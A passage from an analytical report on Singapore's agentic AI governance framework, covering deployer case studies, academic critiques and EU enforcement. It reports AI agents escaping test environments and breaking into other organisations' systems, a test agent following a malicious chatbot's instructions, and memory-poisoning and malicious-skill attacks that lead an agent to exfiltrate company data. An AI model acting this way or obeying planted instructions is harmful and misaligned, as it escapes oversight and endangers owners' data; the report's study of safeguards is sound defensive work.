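Version 1.5 treats an agent from an outside supplier as riskier than one built in-house, because the deployer usually sees less of how it works and has less control over it. IMDA advises deployers to ask suppliers what their agents can do and how they handle data. MSD goes further and, by default, confines the agents built into suppliers' software to that software. It reasons that a supplier will have tested its agent within its own product, but probably not in every combination with other companies' systems.

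IMDA also added advice on managing changes. If a supplier replaces the language model underneath a recruitment agent, the agent may rank applicants differently even though the employer has changed nothing. IMDA therefore lists model updates among the events that should trigger a review, along with new tools, odd behaviour and new legal requirements. Model updates and increases in autonomy may need a full review, while prompt refinements can have a lighter one. Allowing a lighter review for prompts is in some tension with IMDA's own warning that small modifications can have large effects, since rewording one instruction can change an agent's behaviour throughout a task.

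### Dayos and its three tiers

The case study with the most detail on results comes from Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore with operations in the United States. Dayos builds Hero, a platform whose agents work on top of business software from companies such as Oracle and SAP. It used Hero to replace its own installation of ServiceNow, a system for handling IT requests. The new agent reads every internal request, or ticket, judges how urgent and complex it is, then either resolves it or passes it to a person.

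Before the launch, Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores placed each type in a tier, which determined how much the agent was allowed to do.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve the ticket without an engineer |
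| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Releases of live software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

In tier 1, the agent proposes solutions, and the employee who asked for help confirms or objects to each one until the ticket is closed. The agent records its reasoning and a confidence score, and a reviewer audits a sample "biweekly". For a tier 2 ticket, the agent checks logs, queries the connected systems and writes up the probable cause. Dayos will reconsider tier 3 when safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have proved effective in practice.

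Dayos reported that it retired the old system in 45 days and cut its licensing costs by $121,000 a year.

The third question is the cleverest part of the design because it addresses the shortage of reviewers, which IMDA left unsolved. Dayos considers whether people can realistically review the agent's work before deciding how much freedom to give it, and does not give the agent the most dangerous work.

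Tier 1 looks less safe than its label suggests. The person who confirms the agent's solution is the one who asked for it, so an impostor trying to get into a colleague's account would confirm a password reset. Dayos can reset the password again, but by then the impostor could have seen what was in the account. If "biweekly" means every two weeks, the audit might come two weeks too late. Dayos may well have identity checks that prevent this, but the case study does not mention any. It also does not explain why access requests belong in tier 1 and changes to permissions in tier 3, when granting access usually means changing someone's permissions.

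The reported savings are substantial, but they are little evidence that the agent is safe. Dayos did not report how many tickets the agent got wrong or how much it costs to run.

### Approval at OCBC, X0PA and Tencent

OCBC, one of Singapore's largest banks, gave its agents much less freedom. Staff at its private banking subsidiary have to write a source-of-wealth memo explaining how each client became rich. The agents read tax filings, annual reports and property documents and draft the memo. Each does one narrow task, such as extracting figures or checking the draft, and starts only when a fixed workflow calls it. People review the analysis of the documents and approve the final memo, and the system cannot decide whether to accept a client.

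OCBC's design is cautious but only just agentic, because its agents do not choose their own steps in any important way. This limits how much the case can help a company that wants agents to do so. OCBC said it wanted greater consistency and less manual work, but did not report whether it achieved either.

X0PA sells recruitment software whose agents match and rank job applicants, much like the hypothetical screening agent used as an example throughout the account of version 1.0. Recruiters must approve the shortlist and the final selection. They see a matching score and the reasons for the ranking, and can overrule the agent. X0PA also trains recruiters to expect that the agents may misjudge unusual careers or give less certain assessments of people with short records, and that interview agents can miss differences in communication style.

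X0PA deserves credit for listing these weaknesses, because they affect applicants. The agent may misread the career of someone who returns to work after ten years of caring for a parent, for example. But X0PA did not report how often recruiters overrule the ranking, which IMDA now recommends tracking, and it gave no results from a test for bias. Customers' feedback can refine the system, so a recruiter's prejudices could influence later rankings. Version 1.5 still has no category for an applicant whom the agent ranks without any contact.

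Tencent, the Chinese technology company, described approval settings for CodeBuddy, an agent that writes, tests and deploys code. CodeBuddy can read files freely but needs permission to edit them, and that permission expires at the end of the session. It also needs permission to run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A user can make this approval permanent for a project or a command, although a shell command can do more damage than a file edit. As a safeguard, a monitor checks for suspicious commands and requests approval again, even if the user has already approved a similar one.

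CodeBuddy adds a plain-language explanation to complicated commands, including any side effects. This is useful for a tired programmer, but the reviewer may then rely on the agent's own description of the command. IMDA warns elsewhere in version 1.5 that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

### Testing and rollout in government

GovTech introduced two coding agents in October 2025 and a third, Anthropic's Claude Code, in April 2026. In the first phase, it let only its own employees use them, and only on non-critical systems. It also barred connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents use outside tools. Meanwhile, it built central logging and tested a safer route to approved tools. The second phase extends access to developers in other agencies and later to contractors.

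GovTech was fairly open about its problems. Network settings caused trouble at first, and developers found the safer way to connect to outside tools cumbersome because it required complex software on their own machines. The agents also asked for approval too often, so GovTech let users run them in a sandbox, where some commands need no approval. This is a sensible response to alert fatigue because the sandbox limits the damage from a mistake even when nobody is paying attention.

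The most informative case is a joint trial by Google and three Singapore agencies (GovTech, IMDA and the CSA). They tested computer-use agents on three jobs: checking government websites for faults, testing the safety of chatbots, and helping citizens apply for social assistance.

In the social assistance test, the agent received both relevant and irrelevant personal details and had to enter only the relevant ones. In "a significant number of cases" it entered irrelevant ones too. The testers had logged its reasoning at each step and found that it sometimes considered the extra details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to use everything it had received. In another test, a malicious chatbot told the agent to visit arbitrary web addresses, and it sometimes did. The agent also had difficulty copying long chatbot responses accurately because it worked from screenshots.

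IMDA's summary gives no failure rates, so readers can't tell whether "significant" means 10% or 60%. But it describes what the agent did wrong, how the testers found out and what might help, so deployers can learn more from it than from a case in which everything worked.

### IMDA's advice on OpenClaw

Six days before version 1.5, IMDA applied the framework to OpenClaw, an open-source platform that turns a language model into a personal assistant, which users instruct through apps such as WhatsApp or Slack. It had appeared in November 2025 and quickly gained many users. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) draws on the experience of GovTech, the CSA and companies that had experimented with the platform, including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent.

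The document describes OpenClaw's risks plainly. OpenClaw began as a hobby project, and by default it can open any file that the person who installed it can open. It may take orders from anyone in a shared Slack channel. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 security vulnerabilities related to it, over ten of them critical. Users can extend OpenClaw with "skills", which are instruction files often written and shared by strangers. A security company found 341 malicious skills on one marketplace at the start of February and 824 by mid-month.

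OpenClaw also keeps memory between sessions, which makes slow attacks possible. In IMDA's example, an attacker plants one instruction to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports, and another to export any such collection to an external backup. Each instruction looks harmless, but when the agent next writes a financial report, it sends the company's data to the attacker.

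IMDA's advice follows the four dimensions but is more concrete than the framework itself:

- Keep the standard version away from critical systems, and run it on a separate device or cloud instance.
- Use several agents with narrow roles instead of one with access to everything.
- Have the system enforce human approval, because the agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt.
- Put the off switch, the logs and the network limits where the agent cannot change them.
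- Give the agent placeholder passwords, which a separate service replaces with the real ones.
- Test the controls by asking the agent to do forbidden things and by refusing its requests for approval.
- After a compromise, rebuild the system from a clean copy, since a restart may leave the planted instructions in place.

Many of these safeguards take skill to set up. A bank's security team can run a service that swaps passwords, but someone who installed OpenClaw to sort their email probably can't. IMDA recommends stronger safeguards for companies than for personal experiments, and acknowledges that OpenClaw is helpful largely because it has broad access. Every restriction therefore makes it somewhat less useful.

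MLex's *Singapore uses OpenClaw case study to signal AI governance risks* (2026) interpreted the document as a sign of what regulators will expect from companies that deploy agents. That seems plausible, though IMDA says users "can consider adopting" the measures. IMDA could perhaps be so frank because it was writing about somebody else's product. None of the 14 contributors described its own agents in such unflattering detail.

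### How much the case studies prove

The contributors were describing their own work. IMDA, which wants companies to adopt the framework, published the results without mentioning any independent check of the figures. Many contributors also had something to sell. Dayos, X0PA, Terminal 3 and Cyber Sierra, whose agent fills in security questionnaires, described their own technology. OCBC, MSD and GovTech mainly described tools for their own staff, so they had less to gain from favourable publicity.

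Only two of the 14 cases, those of Dayos and Cyber Sierra, put a figure on what the agent saved. Cyber Sierra reported that its agent cut a task at a Hong Kong financial institution from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Its case study is about preventing false answers but doesn't state how many answers were false. None of the 14 cases includes an error rate or an override rate, and none compares an agent that followed IMDA's advice with one that didn't. The cases therefore don't show whether the safeguards made any of these agents safer.

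Several contributors reported problems, all found during testing or a careful rollout. Google and the agencies found the failures described above, GovTech had its early difficulties, and Cyber Sierra noticed during development that its agent relied on expired documents. No contributor described an agent that harmed a customer or had to be withdrawn. The safeguards may have worked, or companies with worse experiences may have kept them private.

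One case that IMDA published without comment conflicts with its own advice to give agents only the data a task needs. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, has 26 internal agents and designed the system to have "access to as much information as possible". The company was stricter with its first public-facing agent, and employees vet each incoming message before it reaches the agent. But the internal agents select the information that the public one receives, so the company relies on a model to determine what is safe to share.

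#### Did the framework change anything?

No organisation that contributed a case study named a practice it had adopted because of the framework, although Baker McKenzie (2026) told clients that the case studies demonstrate how organisations "have operationalised" it. Some of the practices are clearly older than the framework. GovTech began its phased rollout three months before IMDA published version 1.0, and IMDA's advice to make agents follow written procedures cites a method that Grab, the ride-hailing company, had already introduced. PwC and Workday both referred to their own governance rules.

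Companies' existing practices seem to have influenced IMDA's framework more than the framework influenced the companies. This is a reasonable way to write guidance and makes the advice more realistic, but it means the case studies are not evidence that the framework improved anyone's conduct. They are more useful as worked examples. An IT manager can copy Dayos's three questions, for instance.

Rajah & Tann called the update "a significant step forward" and the cases "successful" in *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026). The firm disclosed that one of its lawyers, Rajesh Sreenivasan, had contributed some of the additions, which makes its praise less independent. IMDA's acknowledgements do not include Rajah & Tann, so the list is evidently incomplete.

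#### Who is missing

IMDA's list of contributors includes cloud providers, banks, consultancies, testing firms and many small AI companies, along with a few non-commercial bodies such as the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. It includes no trade union, consumer association or university. OpenAI and Anthropic are not listed either, although IMDA cites guides by both and GovTech uses Anthropic's coding agent. The Ministry of Manpower is not among the agencies listed, even though X0PA and Workday described agents that assess job applicants.

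These gaps probably affected the content. A union might have objected to software that flags "outlier" reviewers, or asked what happens to an employee who rejects more of an agent's proposals than their manager would like. A consumer group would have had good reason to ask how someone can challenge a decision by an agent they never dealt with. IMDA's call for feedback was open to anyone, so these groups may have chosen not to respond. But its questions and its request for deployment cases were mainly of interest to organisations that build or use agents.

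### How many companies use the framework

No public survey appears to have asked how many companies in Singapore know of the framework or follow it. More than 60 companies had clearly read the framework, since they sent feedback on it, but they chose to take part and do not represent Singapore's businesses as a whole.

Two surveys from 2026 cover AI use more generally. TechNode Global (2026) reported on one by the Ministry of Manpower's research department, which surveyed 2,560 private-sector employers between January and March. Most had not adopted AI. Among larger firms, 37.5% were turning to governance frameworks, but the report does not name the frameworks. Much of the fieldwork also took place within weeks of when IMDA launched its framework.

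The other survey produced a much higher figure. *Singapore agentic AI adoption rises to 51% in 2026* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 51% of Singapore enterprises used agentic AI, up from 22% a year earlier. ServiceNow, whose software Dayos replaced with an agent, sponsored the survey of 200 senior leaders. Only 10% of respondents said they had redesigned processes so that AI could complete a multi-step task from end to end, so many of the agents may do fairly little on their own. Even if the 51% figure is right, it measures only how many companies use agents, which they can do without having heard of IMDA's advice.

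Professional advisers provide some indirect evidence. KPMG's *The Agentic Opportunity* (2026) recommends adopting official guidelines and gives Singapore's framework as its example. Baker McKenzie advised clients to compare their internal controls with version 1.5, and the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners was still alerting readers to the update in late July, in *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Companies that pay for such advice have probably heard of the framework, but nobody has published how many acted on it.

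The government has not said how many deployers use the framework either. MDDI promised Parliament in May 2026 that it would monitor how sectors apply the framework, but gave no number then or in its August reply. According to MDDI (2026), the government tracks AI adoption in IMDA's annual report on the digital economy, published since 2023. Adding a question to that report about which guidance companies follow would show how far the framework has spread beyond the organisations that helped to write it.

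## Academic analysis and criticism

Scholarship on the framework is still limited. Most papers that discuss it do so in a paragraph or two of an argument about something else, and three of the six discussed here argue for a technical system to which their authors have close ties. None of the six studied an organisation that uses the framework, so they can show whether IMDA's advice is coherent and what it leaves out, but not whether it makes agents safer.

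There was little earlier research on governing agentic AI. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, searched for work on the subject from 2020 to 2025 and began with more than 3,000 papers. After they removed papers on other kinds of AI and those without peer review, 21 remained, only one of which they label as empirical. All 21 predate IMDA's framework, so Raji and Bashir can compare the framework with earlier ideas but can't report how scholars received it. They also describe it as apparently the only formal framework for agentic AI, which overlooks GovTech's.

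### Deployers or developers?

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, asks whether the developer or the deployer should have the final say when an agent is about to do something with serious consequences. The developer knows the model best, while the deployer decided to use the agent and has to deal with the results. Wang compared official documents from five jurisdictions and placed Singapore and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework "strongly downstream", meaning that both lean strongly towards the deployer.

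Wang argues that deployers bear most of the responsibility under IMDA's framework, without claiming that developers have none. This is a fair reading, since the text affects developers mostly through the contracts that deployers sign with them.

Wang mainly argues that the important facts are local. For example, whether an agent should send a confidential file to an outside law firm depends on whether the company has approved that firm, whether the receiving account is a business account, and whether anyone has authorised that particular transfer. A developer can train its model to be careful with files, but the developer doesn't know any of these facts. Wang adds that whoever makes the decision should bear the consequences, and that a developer with the final say would have "authority without consequence".

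Another concern is concentrated power. Wang cites Stanford figures showing that industry produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, while the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40. Giving these companies the final say over their customers' decisions would increase their power at a time when they are disclosing less.

One objection is that deployers cannot see inside the model or change it. If the model behind a recruitment agent marks down applicants with career gaps, an employer may discover this by testing but usually can't find out why or retrain the model. Wang replies that hidden weaknesses give developers a reason to disclose more, but not to take over their customers' decisions.

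That is a good answer to the question of who should approve the file transfer, but a weaker defence of the framework, because IMDA does not require developers to disclose anything. It advises deployers to question their suppliers, but a supplier can decline to answer. In version 1.5, IMDA also tells deployers to review an agent when its model changes, which helps only if they learn about the change.

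Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Wang treats this finding as a reason to give deployers more control over what agents do, but it is just as much a reason to hold developers accountable for the parts of these systems that only they control.

Some of the legal scholars in Raji and Bashir's review lean that way. Lior (2020) would put much of the burden on manufacturers through strict liability, under which an injured person need not prove fault, but accepts that a developer and a deployer can both be responsible for the same agent. Kolt, another legal scholar, would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it (described in Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). Under Kolt's test, a deployer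 would probably be liable for setting a payment agent's spending limit too high, and a developer might share liability if its model too readily followed instructions hidden in an invoice.

IMDA's principle that humans remain accountable doesn't rule out dividing a loss between the companies involved, since developers employ humans too. Raji and Bashir note that such a division also fits Lior's view that agents need no legal personality of their own. But IMDA gives no formula for dividing the loss.

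Wang ends by proposing a compromise in which developers decide whether to release a dangerous capability, deployers decide whether a particular action goes ahead, and both have a say where both kinds of risk are present. IMDA's framework covers the deployer's decisions and relies on others to govern the models. This is reasonable in a guide for deployers, but a company could follow the guide carefully and still be using an unsafe model.

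Wang recommends Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, a system that attaches a portable record of the approval and evidence to each action. Wang acknowledges that closeness to this system could bias the paper towards deployers, but the comparison of the five jurisdictions doesn't depend on the system, and readers can check it against the documents.

### Can anyone be fully accountable?

IMDA assumes that a company can hold people accountable for what its agents do. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) argues that in some systems no division of responsibility can meet reasonable standards, a result it calls the Accountability Incompleteness Theorem.

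They treat responsibility for an outcome as a whole to be divided among the people and agents involved. A legitimate division has to meet four conditions:

- Attributability: only those who helped to cause the outcome get a share.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share is larger than the probability they could have given the outcome, based on what they did and knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one participant gets a share that isn't trivial.
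- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

They then score each agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often the agent does things its supervisor would not have approved, and the other how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. An agent with 0.6 on the first and 0.7 on the second would score 0.42.

The theorem applies only where people and agents form a feedback loop, so that each influences the other. Since the outcome depends on how everyone in the loop reacts, nobody can fully predict it. Let A be the lowest autonomy score among the agents in such loops, and n the number of participants in the smallest loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no participant can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − A. Under the foreseeability condition, the shares can then total at most n(1 − A). They have to total 1, so the conditions conflict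 whenever

A > 1 − 1/n

For one person and one agent, the threshold is 0.5. If the agent scores 0.42, the person and the agent can each bear up to 58% of the responsibility, so together they can cover all of it. If the agent scores 0.56, each can bear only 44%, and the remaining 12% belongs to nobody.

The proof relies on further assumptions. Each agent's behaviour has to be a mixture of what its supervisor would want and a policy of its own, although the result still holds under small departures from this. The feedback has to settle into a single stable outcome, and the pattern of who influences whom has to stay fixed over the period studied. The model also assumes that people can foresee an outcome to some extent exactly when they have some influence on it.

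Tibebu and Shemtaga apply the formula to hypothetical systems:

| System | Participants in smallest loop | Autonomy score | Threshold | Can the shares cover everything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital decision support | 3 | 0.175 | 0.667 | Yes, easily |
| Financial trading | 3 | 0.621 | 0.667 | Yes, just |
| The same trading system with more autonomy | 3 | 0.700 | 0.667 | No, 10% is left over |
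| Policy drafting for elected officials | No loop | Irrelevant | None | Yes |

The threshold rises with the size of the smallest loop and reaches 0.9 for ten participants. This is a strange feature of the model, because responsibility is usually harder to assign when more people are involved.

#### Deployments that follow IMDA's advice

Many of the deployments IMDA has in mind have no loop. If a recruitment agent scores applications and a recruiter then makes the decisions, the agent influences the recruiter but the recruiter doesn't influence the agent. OCBC's memo-writing agents also have no loop if reviewers correct the drafts themselves. But a human checkpoint can create one, for example if a recruiter rejects a shortlist with a reason and the agent revises and resubmits it. The checkpoint would then bring the deployment within the theorem's scope, although it should also lower the agent's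 autonomy score.

Tibebu and Shemtaga match IMDA's advice to their own measures, treating a smaller action-space and more human oversight as ways to lower autonomy. The match is loose because IMDA keeps action-space and autonomy separate, and because removing a tool lowers their autonomy score only if the agent would have used it in ways the supervisor wouldn't approve. The score should usually be low at IMDA's two most restrictive levels, where a person approves every step or every significant one. At the level where a person only observes, it could be high or low, depending on how closely the agent does what that person would have wanted.

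IMDA sets no maximum for autonomy, so following the framework does not guarantee that a deployment stays below the threshold. It is also hard to tell where real deployments lie relative to that threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 computer-generated systems, which confirmed that their code matched their mathematics. They name measuring autonomy in real deployments as the next step.

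#### The trouble with the foreseeability condition

The proof depends mainly on the foreseeability condition, which is much stricter than ordinary ideas of blame. If a driver runs a red light, with a 1% chance of killing someone, and does kill someone, the condition allows the driver to bear at most 1% of the responsibility, and nobody bears the other 99%. This failure of accountability involves no AI agent and no feedback loop. Below their threshold, Tibebu and Shemtaga exclude such cases by assuming that the participants' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1, but this is seldom true of accidents.

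Blycha and colleagues point out that courts in negligence cases ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. They argue that an agent's unpredictability is therefore part of the risk that a deployer should foresee. A company whose agent deletes a customer's records can't escape blame by proving that nobody could have predicted which command it would use.

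The theorem also conflicts with IMDA's principle that humans should be accountable for everything an agent does, a conflict Tibebu and Shemtaga don't discuss. They let agents hold shares of responsibility. In a loop of one person and one agent with a score of 0.42, the person can bear at most 0.58 of the responsibility, and the agent must hold the rest. This system passes their test, but the person could bear all the responsibility only if the agent's score were zero.

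The theorem is therefore a poor test of whether a deployment is governable, but it identifies a real danger. A company can always name an overseer who answers for everything, and Tibebu and Shemtaga show that this may mean blaming someone who could neither foresee nor influence the outcome. Their result also implies that audits and oversight boards don't help if the agent stays just as autonomous. IMDA's checkpoints can give the overseer some influence, if the overseer has time to use it.

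### The argument over definitions

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared eleven public and private descriptions of agentic AI with technical documentation from six AI companies. They criticise Singapore for not defining agentic AI explicitly and for treating it as "human-out-of-the-loop" decision-making, in which nobody oversees what the system does.

This criticism addresses the wrong document. Osmond and Jego's paper is dated 31 March 2026, more than two months after IMDA published version 1.0 of the agentic AI framework, but its footnotes cite the second edition of the Model AI Governance Framework, from 2020. The 2026 framework does define agentic AI, and Raji and Bashir quote the definition in full.

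Some of Osmond and Jego's general complaints could still apply to the newer text. They object to describing software in human terms because, they argue, a language model predicts text and doesn't deliberate. In their view, words like "reasoning" lead regulators to worry about a machine's judgement instead of its permissions and the code around it. IMDA does write about agents that reason and plan, but most of its technical advice concerns tools, permissions, sandboxes and logs, as Osmond and Jego would want. The vocabulary is also hard to avoid, and their own proposed definition describes a system "perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions".

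They also reject the idea that autonomy comes in levels. They argue that a chatbot becomes an agent when a program runs the model in a loop, in which the model's output triggers a tool and the result goes back to the model until the task is finished. This is a difference in structure rather than degree, and it explains well what separates an agent from a chatbot. But designers still have to decide how often the loop should stop for approval, and IMDA's four levels describe that choice. Tencent's coding agent, for example, can read files freely but needs permission to edit them, so one loop can have different settings for different actions.

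Osmond and Jego also criticize other documents, including guidance from New South Wales. They say that regulators mistake stored text for learning, when the model itself stays the same after deployment. This is true of most agents, but stored text can still change what an agent does. IMDA's advice on OpenClaw describes how an attacker can plant instructions in an agent's memory that take effect much later. A company that reviewed its agent only when the model changed would miss such an attack.

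Osmond and Jego are most persuasive when they criticise a company's publicity. In October 2025 the Bank of Singapore, OCBC's private bank, announced an agentic tool for writing source-of-wealth reports and said that such systems pursue goals with "intelligent initiative". Osmond and Jego point out that the tool does nothing until an employee uploads documents. OCBC's case study in version 1.5, apparently about the same tool, is much more sober and describes agents that start only when a fixed workflow calls them. IMDA's questions about autonomy and oversight may have encouraged the plainer description, though one example can't establish that.

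### Other companies' agents and people outside the contract

Blycha and colleagues see limited visibility across organisations as the main problem with version 1.5's additions on third-party agents and multi-agent systems. A company can log its own agents and train its own reviewers, but it has much less information about another organisation's agents, and the people accountable within the company cannot see those agents acting.

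Current technical protocols leave what Blycha and colleagues call a "legal attribution gap". If a hospital's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent, for example, the protocols can confirm that the sales agent exists and has permission to connect, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether it had authority to offer a 30% discount. IMDA acknowledges part of this gap when it describes its advice on agent identity as interim.

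One proposal is for an independent registry that links every agent to an identified person or company. Each agent would carry a machine-readable statement of its authority. Software would check this statement before the agent acted, and the owner could revoke it. Under the proposal, Singapore could build on Corppass, its system for authorising people to act on behalf of organisations. The parties could also agree in advance how to divide losses, which would make the risk easier to price and insure.

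The proposal would help most with "orphan" agents, whose deployer has dissolved or concealed its identity. But it needs wide participation, because an unregistered agent has no record to check. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions, and they are arguing for their own architecture.

A registry based on contracts also does little for people who are not party to those contracts. If an AI recruitment agent wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant might learn whose agent it was, but the employer's contract with its supplier gives the applicant no obvious right to compensation. Blycha and colleagues say they did not examine how a recorded mandate affects liability to third parties, and IMDA's framework does not address applicants in this position either.

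Some foreign decisions suggest how courts might respond. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which the airline failed to convince the tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also cite *Mobley v Workday*, in which a US court allowed a claim that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent. Workday is among the companies that contributed case studies to version 1.5. Singapore's courts do not have to follow either decision, but both make it harder to argue that nobody is responsible for what the software does.

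According to Blycha and colleagues, Kolt has identified a perverse incentive in the existing law of agency, which governs when one person answers for another's acts. If an operator's liability depends on how much control it has over an AI agent, the operator could avoid liability by not controlling the agent at all. IMDA advises deployers to keep control through permissions, checkpoints and monitoring. A court that applied the control test mechanically could therefore treat a careful deployer more harshly than one that ignored this advice. Strict liability would remove the incentive, but Blycha and colleagues fear that it would discourage companies from using agents unless they had a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

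### Voluntary advice or binding rules

One argument for binding rules is that the benefits and harms of agents often fall on different people. An employer saves money by cutting back on human review, and a rejected applicant may never find out. The framework also does not require organisations to report agents' failures externally, so IMDA learns about them mainly from those that choose to report.

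Singapore's own agencies are subject to binding rules as well as advice. Blycha and colleagues note that these obligations are in IM8, a government instruction manual for digital systems, and in ministry circulars. The government has not published the whole manual, but a 2024 revision introduced controls that depend on the level of risk. Mandatory rules for digital systems are therefore workable at least inside government, although a ministry can change an internal manual much more easily than Parliament can change a statute.

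The usual reply is that early binding rules would soon have been out of date, and some of the best evidence comes from critics of existing rules. Osmond and Jego argue that the European Union's AI Act depends on a system having a fixed "intended purpose", which fits badly with agents that work out their own steps. Saloustrou, one of the scholars in Raji and Bashir's review, also doubts that the Act can deal with highly autonomous agents. Even Blycha and colleagues, who want new legal infrastructure, expect their survey of technical governance tools to have limited long-term use because the tools are changing quickly. IMDA also revised its own framework after four months.

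This is a strong argument against writing technical controls into a statute, but a much weaker one against broader duties. Requirements to tell applicants that an agent assessed them and to report serious failures would make sense whatever model the agent used. Parliament could make a few such duties binding and leave the choice of controls to IMDA, which could keep revising its advice. None of these papers compares results under voluntary and binding rules, so they can clarify the choice but can't show which approach would prevent more harm.

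IMDA also relies on companies for its technical material, and their advice may favour safeguards that they sell. Such sources are hard to avoid because these companies build the systems and know most about them. Osmond and Jego used the documentation of six companies, including Google and Microsoft, as their standard of technical accuracy. More independent testing would let IMDA check what vendors say about their safeguards.

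In *Trust Without Trusting*, Kroehl (2026) also makes the voluntary framework sound stricter than it is, writing that it "requires" each agent to carry a verifiable digital identity and an audit trail showing who authorised its actions. IMDA only recommends agent identities. Kroehl works for MolTrust, which runs identity infrastructure for agents and would benefit if companies believed they had to have it. Blycha and colleagues more accurately describe the framework as voluntary and its measures as recommendations.

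The difference between advice and obligation matters because few people will check the framework every time somebody cites it. Several law firms had already used similar language with their clients. If enough papers and client notes repeat it, buyers may start to demand agent identities in their contracts, and an expert witness might one day describe them as normal practice. Companies would then have to treat IMDA's advice as binding, although neither IMDA nor Parliament had decided to make it so.

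## How European and British rules treat AI agents

Some of what IMDA recommends is already a legal duty in the European Union, or will become one. The EU's AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024. Lawmakers wrote it before agents were widely on sale, and it does not define them. Britain has no general AI statute, so its binding rules for agents come mainly from data protection and consumer law.

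The European Commission considers the AI Act's definitions of an "AI system" and a "general-purpose AI model" sufficient to cover agents, and sees no need for a separate category. It gives this view in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help site for companies, but calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

### Duties on the model and duties on the use

The EU's AI Act can apply both to the language model inside an agent and to the purpose the agent is used for. The provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) is the company that develops it and puts it on the market. That company must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced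 models must also address "systemic risks", which include cyberattacks and loss of human control. A model's autonomy and use of tools can help determine whether it belongs in this group.

These duties on developers are the biggest difference from IMDA's framework. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* points out that a model provider's compliance work does not cover an agent that another company builds on the model. For example, a recruitment software vendor that adds instructions, memory and an email tool to another company's model has to check its own duties.

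Those duties are heaviest for "high-risk" uses. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which certain uses count as high-risk, among them employment, education and access to essential services. The provider of such a system has to meet a series of requirements, three of which closely resemble IMDA's advice:

- Article 13, on transparency, requires instructions that tell the deployer how accurate the system is and where it may fail.
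- Article 14, on human oversight, requires a design that lets people understand, override and stop the system, and that makes them aware of automation bias.
- Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to outsiders who try to manipulate the system.

A job applicant might hide an instruction to the screening agent in a CV. IMDA leaves the defence to the employer, but under Article 15 of the EU AI Act the vendor would have to protect the agent against such attacks before selling it. The vendor seems better placed to do this, since it can change the software and a typical employer can't.

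### What applies now, and who enforces it

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

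Other parts of the Act do apply. Since 2 August 2026, interactive AI systems have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act also bans AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in harmful ways. This ban could apply to a sales agent that learns to target confused customers.

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It also supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most others. The AI Office would therefore supervise an assistant that OpenAI builds on its own model, but a national authority would normally supervise a small vendor's recruitment agent built on the same model.

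The duties on model providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. The Commission can now demand information and access to a model, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to most breaches of the high-risk and transparency rules, while fines for prohibited practices can reach 7% or €35 million.

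It is less certain that the Commission has enough people to use these powers. Of the AI Office's 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Three civil society groups complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify it, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

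### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

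OpenAI and Anthropic came under closer scrutiny because their agents had left test environments that summer and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

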